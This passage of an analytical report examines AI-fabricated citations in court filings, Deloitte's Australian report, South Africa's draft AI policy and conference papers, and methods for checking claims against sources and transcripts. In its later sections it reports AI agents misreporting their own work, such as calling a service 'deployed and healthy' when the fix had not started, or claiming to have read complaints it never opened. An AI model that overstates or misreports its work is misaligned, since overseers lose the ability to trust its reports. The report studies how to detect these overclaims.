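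The records are even less informative about which AI tools were used. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named one, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 cases involving lawyers. Some of the named tools were made for legal research, so output from specialised tools still needs to be checked.

### How fakes pass several reviewers

In *Mata*, the opponent checked the brief after a colleague had failed to. Both sides failed to check in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi dealt with in June 2026. Each side had a lead lawyer from another state and a local lawyer, and the court's rules make the local lawyer responsible for the conduct of the case.

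The city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, cited four invented cases in two briefs. Kathleen Wilson, the opposing lead lawyer, answered one of these briefs, apparently without challenging the invented case in it, and cited two invented cases in her answer. All four lawyers first learned about the fakes in their filings from the judge, Sharion Aycock, who couldn't find the cases. One of the city's invented cases was apparently presented as Aycock's own decision, since its docket number included her initials, "SA", which also appear in the *Withers* docket number.

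Several safeguards should have prevented this. Williams, a partner, ignored her firm's written policy that lawyers must check the output of its AI research software. She told the court that the software was built for the places where her firm usually practised, which didn't include Mississippi. Wilson's local colleague discussed the substance of the drafts with her but didn't look up the citations. Williams's local colleague had let her add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and she did the same with these.

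Williams argued that she had stated the law correctly even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such a result a "stroke of pure luck". As in the violin example, the conclusion may have been right even though the argument for it was wrong.

Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500, barred them from her district's federal court for two years, and fined the local lawyers $1,000 each. She had already cancelled the trial planned for March 2026. The two clients now had to find new lawyers, though Withers could represent himself instead.

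Courts don't always punish local lawyers who sign briefs with citation errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

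A lawyer who files fake citations may not start checking them even after an opponent catches some. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which opposing counsel found six nonexistent cases in a lawyer's opening brief. The lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in later papers, for a total of 23. At the hearing, he said in his defense that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake citations.

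Invented cases have also got past judges, who are the last reviewers. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that didn't exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the order for the judge to sign. Charlotin also lists a January 2026 case at the Andhra Pradesh High Court in India, in which a judge used AI and four of the cited cases were fabricated. These errors are especially harmful because lawyers can cite a real court order in good faith without knowing that its reasoning depends on fake cases.

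### The duty to check

In US federal courts, the duty to check a filing comes mainly from Rule 11. Anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that existing law supports the filing's arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. This duty is the same whether a colleague or an AI system wrote the text.

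Aycock applied an objective standard, so an honest belief that the cases were real was no defence. Sanctions can be harder to justify when a judge considers them without a request from the other side. In New York, Castel had to find bad faith, so he closely examined what each lawyer knew and when. If the other side requests sanctions, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

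Rule 11 already covers invented cases, so courts disagree about whether they need new rules. One state changed its rules in 2026 to require verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a special certificate for AI use but decided against it.

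Some judges impose extra checks only on people who have already filed fake citations. A federal court in Georgia ordered one lawyer to attach to every document a sworn statement that the lawyer had personally checked every citation and quotation. A court in Montana told a man without a lawyer to file paper copies of every source he cited. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), from the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, reports Shay Elbaum's proposal to require copies of all unpublished cases cited.

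A sworn statement adds little unless the signer checks the citations, and LoDuca signed his brief in *Mata* under penalty of perjury without checking them. Requiring copies of the cited opinions lets the judge examine them, but the lawyers in *Mata* submitted copies that ChatGPT had written. Those fakes were easy to recognise in 2023. A current model would probably write a much more convincing opinion, so a copy is useful only if it comes from the court or an established legal database.

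### Sanctions and deterrence

Vaquill found a median monetary penalty of $3,000 among the US lawyer cases for which Charlotin lists an amount. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. Of the 587 lawyer cases, 116 involved a professional sanction, such as a referral to a disciplinary body.

Some courts have become tougher. The law firm Steptoe notes that *Withers* came five days after another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended two immigration lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The suspension lasted six months, and each lawyer had to pay $2,500. Others remain lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

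The best-known cases may not be typical. By Langham's figures, 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19%) led to monetary sanctions, compared with 58 of the 668 (9%) from the first seven months of 2026. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a decision on sanctions, so the true drop is likely smaller.

Judges often reduce the penalty for lawyers who quickly admit that their filings contain fabricated citations. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This leniency gives lawyers a reason to correct errors once someone finds them, but less reason to check citations before filing, since they can expect a smaller penalty if they apologise.

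Sanctions alone don't seem to deter people reliably. In February 2026, almost three years after *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. Wilson apologised to Aycock in January 2026, then filed two more documents with invented cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days.

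But the database records only the cases where deterrence failed. A lawyer who reads about *Withers* and then checks every citation never appears in it. Five repeat offenders in 114 cases could mean that most lawyers learn from being caught, though many might not have repeated the mistake anyway. None of the available counts compares courts that introduced tougher rules with similar courts that didn't, before and after the change. That comparison would be much better evidence than the worldwide total.

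Deterrence is also least likely to work on the largest group, because a person who goes to court once in a lifetime has no licence to lose and probably doesn't read about sanctions. If the number of cases really fell during 2026, Charlotin's explanation that AI tools improved seems more plausible than the explanation that penalties suddenly took effect, since better tools help even people who have never heard of *Mata*.

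### More use, worse use or better detection

US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, by Vaquill's count. The recorded number is the product of how many filings lawyers wrote with AI, how often those filings contained an invented case, and how often a court noticed and wrote about it. Any of these could have changed. The following figures are invented, but every row after the first gives roughly the increase Vaquill found.

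| Scenario | Filings written with AI | Share with an invented case | Share of those that a court writes about | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 2% | 7% | 14 |
| Only use grows | 150,000 | 2% | 7% | 210 |
| Only use gets worse | 10,000 | 30% | 7% | 210 |
| Only detection improves | 10,000 | 2% | 100% | 200 |
| Use and detection grow, errors halve | 50,000 | 1% | 42% | 210 |

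In the last row, lawyers using AI have become twice as reliable, but the number of recorded cases is 15 times as high.

AI use and the detection of fake citations have probably both grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The survey didn't cover the solo lawyers who appear most often in the database. Judges now look for fakes, as Aycock did, and so do opponents who have read about earlier cases. Charlotin also began collecting cases only in 2025 and had to search for older decisions, so he may have missed more from 2023 and 2024.

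No comparable evidence shows that the error rate per AI-written filing rose. Better models should have lowered it, although new users may be less careful than early ones. More use and better detection are enough to explain the growth in recorded cases, but the records can't rule out less careful use.

Court records also don't provide a rate of errors per filing. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. But many court cases never involve a brief that cites precedent, and others involve dozens. Nobody knows how many of the filings were written with AI, or how many fake citations went unnoticed.

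Courts miss at least some fabricated citations. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge warned a man about AI but didn't establish whether his brief contained fakes. Charlotin's checking program then found at least two, along with several misrepresented sources.

### Bad arguments with real citations

The records are weakest on errors other than invented cases. Of 50 entries that Charlotin lists for 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 include at least one fabrication. Sixteen include a misrepresented source, but none has misrepresentation as its only problem. This probably reflects what courts notice, since a citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to detect than a fabricated one. A judge who has found a fake also has a reason to read the other citations more closely.

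As AI tools improve, the problem may be shifting from invented cases to false quotations and statements of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that it now often takes these forms. Such errors can also survive a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and the next day filed a new version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In *Couvrette*, a similar correction deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were supposed to support, and the judge called it a cover-up.

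A brief can also cite real cases accurately and still argue badly, for example by choosing the wrong argument or ignoring a precedent that hurts the client. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* argues that courts can search for a case but have much more trouble proving that a lawyer did no analysis of their own. Courts also rarely have reason to try. As Castel noted in *Mata*, Rule 11 doesn't punish a statement of law merely for being incorrect. A lawyer who files a weak AI-written argument with real citations usually just loses, and the judge has no need to mention AI.

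## Case reports from consulting, government and science

A lawyer's brief has an opponent who gains by finding faults in it, but consulting reports, government policies and scientific papers mostly have only the reviewers their institutions choose. A fault those reviewers miss stays until an outsider happens to notice it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. This partly automated system penalises jobseekers on welfare who don't meet their obligations, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and the final report on 4 July.

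Deloitte's own team had reviewed the report, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the footnotes. Emails the department later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems three days before the report was due. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. None concerned whether the cited works existed.

Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the faults after publication. According to Paoli (2025) in Fortune, he recognised one invented book at once. Its supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, is a law professor at the same university, and she confirmed that the book didn't exist. On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the employment department about these and other errors, and the department demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day.

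| Source cited in the report | What the journalist wrote | Deloitte's correction that evening |
|---|---|---|
| A book by Burton Crawford about the welfare agency Centrelink, cited six times | The book doesn't exist | One chapter on law and machines that she had co-written, for all six citations |
| An article by Carolyn Adams on lessons from social security | The article doesn't appear to exist | Her article about the information commissioner's office, plus a paper by two other scholars |
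| An article by Terry Carney on automated compliance | The real article has a different title and argues against the kind of system it was cited for | The correct title |

Deloitte told the newspaper that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources" and that the content of each article was accurate. It assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list.

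Rudge then found an invented quotation in the report. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) describes how the report quoted a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about the automated debt scheme known as robo-debt. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26, but the judge's orders did not contain those paragraphs or the quoted words. The case had ended in consent orders, which the parties agree between themselves, so there was no judgment to quote.

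Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a letter that, with the employment department's consent, it had used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the framework's program code. After finishing the review, its staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format citations". The staff had been trained to check AI output against source materials, but their checks had caught only some of the errors.

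The employment department replied that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, and asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte repaid this instalment, about 22% of the original contract.

The department also went through the footnotes itself. Its spreadsheet for the final report has about 140 entries. Officials marked about a third for review and couldn't find the source for roughly half of those. The others had smaller faults, such as a wrong year or report number. The officials checked whether the details were right, not whether each source supported the text, and they still missed mistakes. They passed two entries for the same work on Dutch welfare, although one placed it in a book and the other in a journal.

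Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a further review, and the firm delivered a new version on 26 September. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* reported that only 127 of the 141 sources in the original reference list remained. Deloitte had also rewritten the *Amato* summary and edited the body of the report for clarity. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" to readers.

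In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department replaced the September version too, in February 2026, "to address identified corrections", according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft had 86 pages and 67 references. At least six of the cited sources didn't exist, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. On 24 April, an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the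 draft. The news site News24 reported the false references the next day.

By then the draft had passed through internal review, the ministry and the Cabinet. Malatsi told members of parliament that nobody had raised a concern at any stage. "We did not individually go through the verification of each reference," he said, according to ITWeb. His department learned of the problem from the press.

It is still unclear how the false references got into the draft. Two officials admitted that they had used ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, pointed instead to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but she wouldn't confirm that the references came from it. A check of the first draft would have caught any references copied from the Chilean text, but only a check after the last edit would have caught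 any that ChatGPT added during editing. Deloitte said its errors also arose at the end, when staff thought that only formatting was left.

The department at first said the false references didn't affect the policy's substance (Madhomu, 2026). But on 26 April Malatsi called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and withdrew the whole draft. The department suspended the two officials and appointed an unpaid panel of experts to assess the policy's positions, evidence and references. It planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but by September Malatsi was promising one by March, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026).

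BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) reports that another department, Home Affairs, suspended officials over AI-generated sources at about the same time.

### When the conclusions can stand

Deloitte gave the same defence in Canada as in Australia. A report it wrote for a provincial government cited a nonexistent paper under the name of Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing. She had worked with only three of the six other listed authors. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, and that the corrections "do not impact the report findings".

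This defence can be true. Much of the Australian report came from comparing program code with the law, reading internal documents and interviewing people. If the code pauses someone's payment when the law doesn't allow it, that finding holds even if the report also cites an invented book about the rule of law. At least once, the book added little to the argument. In the first version of the Statement of Assurance, which the employment department published, Deloitte cited it alongside a real article after "See, eg", which lawyers use to introduce an example.

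The Commonwealth ombudsman had already found hundreds of payment suspensions unlawful, which was consistent with the report's conclusions. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that the recommendations could no longer be trusted, partly because Deloitte had used AI for the core analysis. But according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*, he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

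The defence fails when a claim depends on the invented source. For example, a report might cite a study to show that a bonus keeps 30% more nurses in rural hospitals, then calculate from that figure that the bonus pays for itself. If the study doesn't exist, the report has no evidence for that conclusion.

The *Amato* passage is closer to this case, because the report used the quotation to state what the law requires. The statement may still be correct, but the report gave no valid reason to believe it. Deloitte conceded in September that its summary of *Amato* contained errors, which contradicts its assurance in August that only the footnotes and reference list were affected.

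The replacement references also cast doubt on Deloitte's account. If its staff had read real sources and AI had merely garbled the titles, the correct titles should fit the text. That may be what happened with Carney's article, since the wrong title corresponded to a real article in the same journal issue, but it is a poor explanation for the Burton Crawford book. Deloitte wrote that it had given the AI tool its complete source list, so the firm should have been able to look up which work it originally meant. Instead, it replaced six citations to at least three different parts of the book with a single chapter.

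Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of the replacement works, told the Australian Financial Review that the two works didn't support one of the citations and might support two others only in a general way. She thought the statements in the report didn't seem to come from reading the works, and Burton Crawford agreed.

If that is right, the conclusions may still hold, but only because the references never supported them. The report would then have presented its authors' opinions as the findings of scholars. A client can test how much a claim depends on a false reference by deleting the reference and checking what other support the claim has. The letters the Australian departments released contain no such analysis, only Deloitte's assurance that the findings were unaffected.

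The South African withdrawal doesn't show that the policy's proposals were wrong either. Malatsi objected that the draft had lost its credibility, but he didn't identify any proposal, such as the planned AI Safety Institute, that depended on an invented source.

### Counting false references in scientific papers

Cases like these show that invented sources can pass several layers of review, and in fair detail how. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar documents passed the same kind of review without such faults, or with faults that no outsider looked for. Invented sources are easier to count in scientific conference papers, because conferences publish all the papers they accept.

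GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Its tool flagged references that it couldn't find through web searches, academic databases or the identifiers that publishers assign to articles. GPTZero's staff then checked the flagged references by hand and judged that 100 of them, in 53 papers, were probably invented by AI, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five expert reviewers had read each of these papers.

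Papers with false references made up 1.1% of those scanned, but if the average paper has 50 references, only about one reference in 2,400 was false. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, although anyone can look up the references it listed.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 cited at least one work that doesn't exist. Half of these papers appeared at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, and Sakai and colleagues conclude that the problem is growing rapidly. This is plausible, since most of the affected papers were from 2025, but conferences differ in size, so the share of papers affected at each conference would be a better measure of growth than the number.

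The most cautious count comes from research on computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that researchers manually checked 464 candidate references and could confirm fabricated details in 30. One of these gave the title and venue of a real paper, but all the listed authors were wrong. They were prominent scholars in the field who had published nothing together that year.

At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number of references verified as false rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. But those 17 appeared in only seven papers, and a single paper at another conference contained seven false references. A few careless teams can therefore change the total greatly, so the number of affected papers is more informative than the number of false references.

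Some of the errors found in such audits could be ordinary human mistakes, such as misspelled names, wrong years and errors copied from other papers' reference lists. The smaller faults in Deloitte's footnotes were of this sort, although AI could have produced them too. It is harder to see how someone would accidentally cite an article that never existed.

The dates are better evidence that AI is responsible. In computing education, the verified fabrications appeared only in the most recent papers. If they were human mistakes, some should have turned up in older papers too. However, 434 of the 464 candidates didn't meet the researchers' standard for fabrication, so treating every suspicious reference as an AI invention would greatly exaggerate the problem.

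NeurIPS had instructed its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations. After GPTZero published its results, the organisers told reporters that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, the same defence Deloitte used. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has warned authors that invented references can lead to rejection without a full review. Penalties give authors a reason to check, but the NeurIPS result suggests that conferences shouldn't rely on reviewers to catch what authors miss. It would be more reliable to search for every reference automatically at submission and have a person check the ones the search can't find.

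### Why false references are the errors that surface

Anyone can check in about a minute whether a book exists, and the named author can help, as Burton Crawford did, because authors know what they have written. Rudge didn't need the department's program code for this, or Deloitte's interview records, which the firm kept on file and didn't publish. To find a faulty inference in the analysis of the code, he would have needed the code and enough time to understand it.

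Citing a nonexistent source is also hard to defend. The journalist objected that books by Burton Crawford cited in Deloitte's report didn't exist, and Deloitte had to remove them. The journalist also objected that Carney's article argued against the sort of system the report cited it to justify. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic", corrected the title and defended the citation. This second objection was closer to the substance of the report, but only someone who knew both the article and the recommendation could judge it.

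Published cases, like court records, contain a disproportionate number of invented references. A report with real sources and a bad argument may be just as wrong without anyone outside the institution noticing.

It is harder to say how much a false reference should lower a reader's trust in the rest of a document. It shows that nobody properly checked that reference in the final version, but doesn't show that anyone neglected the data or calculations.

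An example with invented numbers shows what a reader would need to know. Suppose 10% of reports contain a seriously flawed analysis, and false references appear in 20% of the flawed reports and 4% of the sound ones. Then 36% of reports with a false reference have a seriously flawed analysis, which is more than three times the overall rate, although most are still sound. Of the reports without a false reference, 8.5% are flawed, so clean references provide very little reassurance.

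The true figures could be quite different. The audits counted references and didn't test the science. If AI tools mostly damage references after people have done careful work, which is roughly Deloitte's account, a false reference is only weak evidence of flawed analysis, but it is strong evidence if the people who skip checking references also skip checking calculations. Researchers could test this by having experts check the analysis in the 53 NeurIPS papers and a matched set without false references. The experts wouldn't be told which papers were which.

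Reference-checking software may also make false references less useful as a warning sign. An author who runs it before submitting a paper can remove every invented source without reading any of the real ones. The number of false references would then fall even if the reasoning were no better.

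## Attaching checkable evidence to each claim

Attaching evidence to each claim in a report can help a reviewer more than removing invented references, which makes the report look cleaner but doesn't help the reviewer judge the remaining claims. The evidence helps only if checking a claim takes less effort than redoing the work, and if the evidence comes from somewhere other than the model's own writing.

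People check more when checking takes less effort. In the earlier example from Kuhle's model, readers checked only authors with a reputation between 0.30 and 0.85. If attached evidence cut the effort of checking from 0.3 to 0.1, they would check everyone between 0.10 and 0.95.

The origin of the evidence matters because a model can also write the evidence, as ChatGPT did with the opinions in *Mata*. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their program looks for the source of each number in an AI-written paper, and during development they noticed it was searching the paper itself. They then restricted it to program-generated files such as logs and results tables. Those files can still be wrong, because the agent usually wrote the program that produced them, but they don't depend on the agent's later description of what it found.

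Even an independent database can contain a fake case. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, included the full text of *Varghese*, one of the invented cases, because Castel had attached a copy to his opinion. Both removed it within a few days.

### Splitting a report into claims

The first step is to split the text into claims, the smallest statements that a reviewer can check separately. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) does this for answers from eight systems that look up legal texts before responding. On questions about the EU's data protection law, a system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer. On average, only 1.5% of the claims in an answer lacked support, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. A reviewer who accepts or rejects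 whole answers would therefore either let many unsupported claims through or discard many supported ones.

Splitting also separates what an agent tested from what it inferred. For the plugin that passed a test with a stand-in but hung in real use, Yang and colleagues suggest the agent should have reported the stand-in test's result and said it hadn't yet checked startup with the real services.

Here is an invented example, including the studies it cites. An AI agent writes this report for a company that wants fewer customers to give up at the checkout:

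> Shorter forms reduce abandoned orders (Okafor, 2021), especially on phones (Lindqvist, 2019). In our trial, the new form cut abandonment from 31% to 24%. I read all 12 customer complaints about the old form. The new form works in every browser we support.

The four sentences contain six claims worth checking:

| Claim | Evidence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor found that shorter forms reduce abandonment | The journal's contents list | Look up the cited issue and page | Fails: a different article is on that page |
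| Lindqvist found a larger effect on phones | The passage about phones in the article | Read the passage and the text around it | Fails: the article exists but found no difference |
| Abandonment was 31% with the old form | The trial's results file | Find the value and read its label | Holds |
| Abandonment was 24% with the new form | The same file | Find the value and read its label | Fails: 24% is for returning customers only, and the overall figure is 29% |
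| The agent read all 12 complaints | The transcript | Count the complaints it opened | Fails: it opened nine |
| The form works in every supported browser | The raw test output and the list of browsers | Compare the two | Not established: no test ran in Safari |

None of these checks requires repeating the trial. They reduce the apparent improvement from seven percentage points to two, which could change the company's decision. The last result means only that nobody has tested the form in Safari, not that it fails there.

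### Checking that a source exists

AI-written text still needs its references checked, and software can do this by looking them up in a database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

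The researchers then tested AI systems as citation checkers. They used excerpts from legal briefs filed before 2022, half of which they had altered to include false citations, and AI-written summaries of court decisions. Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its objections that are correct.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
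| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about six in ten of its objections were wrong. That share would be even larger in ordinary filings, where false citations are presumably rarer than in this test.

Gaps in the database caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that returned nothing in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others through further searches. A reviewer who can't find a citation in one database should therefore search elsewhere before accusing the author of inventing it.

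### Checking that a source supports the claim

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer's brief, prepared with Westlaw's AI tool CoCounsel, cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had relied on staff to supervise the tool's output. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that citing real cases did not excuse him. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

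Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and a model then writes an answer from them. This makes it much easier to cite real documents. But in *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that the answers were often still unreliable. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cited *Miranda v. Arizona* would count, because *Miranda* is about police questioning.

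They wrote or collected 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Because Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer, or answered without citations, on 62% of the questions, its 17% rate means that nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Searching for the quoted words would not catch some of these errors. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The opinion contained similar words, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner. Lexis+ AI cited a Missouri case for a law against sleeping on state land but did not mention that the court had struck down the law in that same case.

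The attached evidence should include the exact passage and enough surrounding text to show who is speaking and what the court decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that whether a source supports a legal claim also depends on jurisdiction, date and the stage of the case. A page number alone may not be enough. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 with search tools caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

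Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, so the rates are for products that the vendors have since changed or replaced. Both vendors disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, but a legal blog quoted by LLRX complained that neither vendor published its data.

Newer tests use other products and measures. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions, mostly typical of everyday legal work, to three legal AI products and ChatGPT. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the four products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80%. The legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality. The scores are averages that include partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The test didn't include Lexis or Westlaw. Participants could withdraw before publication, which may have made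 the published results look better.

Das and colleagues' 2026 test uses a measure closer to Magesh and colleagues', but it covers systems that researchers built rather than commercial ones. For keyword search with GPT-5, 20.1% of answers about data protection law and 8.3% of answers about a national civil code contained at least one unsupported claim. The 8.3% may be too low, because Das and colleagues also report that 16.6% of the civil code answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicts. This second count is stricter and should never exceed the first, so the two figures can't both be right as defined.

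The three tests therefore can't show whether error rates have fallen since 2024, but they show that linking an answer to a real document isn't enough, because someone still has to read the document.

### Linking numbers to the results that produced them

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, described earlier, uses this formula to score how well the words around a number match the label of each possible source:

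s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the result's label and file path. The numerator is the number of words they share, and the denominator lowers the score when either set is long and general. Suppose a sentence has nine such words, a label has five, and three appear in both. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 3/(√11 × √9), or 0.30. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

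One paper reported a result of 0.1000. The value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't approve it. Two people searching the files for the right result would have faced the same 24 candidates, unranked.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested both this word matching and the checker's comparison with slightly altered numbers. Among 211 reported results that they had labelled by hand, 76% of those with a matching value anywhere were traceable to the right source. Requiring the words to match well raised this to 92%. Adding the comparison with altered numbers didn't raise it further, but it did protect against coincidental matches. When the researchers deliberately made numbers wrong, word matching alone approved 18.9% of them, and the two together approved 1.3%.

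However, the full checker passes only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. An AI verifier can help sort the others, since 80% of those it labeled traceable were traceable, but a person still has to examine the rest.

The low approval rate also complicates comparisons between agents. In the human-labelled samples, the checker recognised only a third to two-fifths of traceable numbers. It approved 63% of the numbers in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers, so its recognition rate there must have been much higher, even if every number was traceable. Some of the gap between agents may therefore reflect how easily the checker can match their files rather than how well their numbers are supported.

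It would be simpler to have a program insert each value from the results file than to retype it, and the program can also add a link to the run that produced the value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misattributions they found. The author still has to select the right entry, but the reviewer can see which one they chose.

A reader can sometimes test a number without any files. GRIM, a method Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 can't be right.

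### Taking the account of actions from the transcript

A program can extract much of a work report from the transcript, including which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what they returned. The model then only has to explain what these records mean. In OverclaimBench, the list of opened files would reveal which files the agent hadn't read, without anyone having to interpret the agent's wording.

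The list must also identify the version of the work that each result concerns. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it concerned the previous version, and the fixed one hadn't started. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success include the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified.

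Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check reports that agents have already written. It uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the transcript, following instructions based on the team's categories of false claims. For example, it checks whether a result belongs to the right file or version, and whether a claim of completion covers everything the user asked for. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence for its verdict.

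The researchers compared it with a plain request to the same model to find any unfaithful claims. Both methods had the full report and transcript. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 ordinary work reports, and the published percentages imply these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims found (of 484) | False alarms (among 1,872 faithful claims) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 93.06% |
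| Plain request | 289 | 78 | 80.42% |

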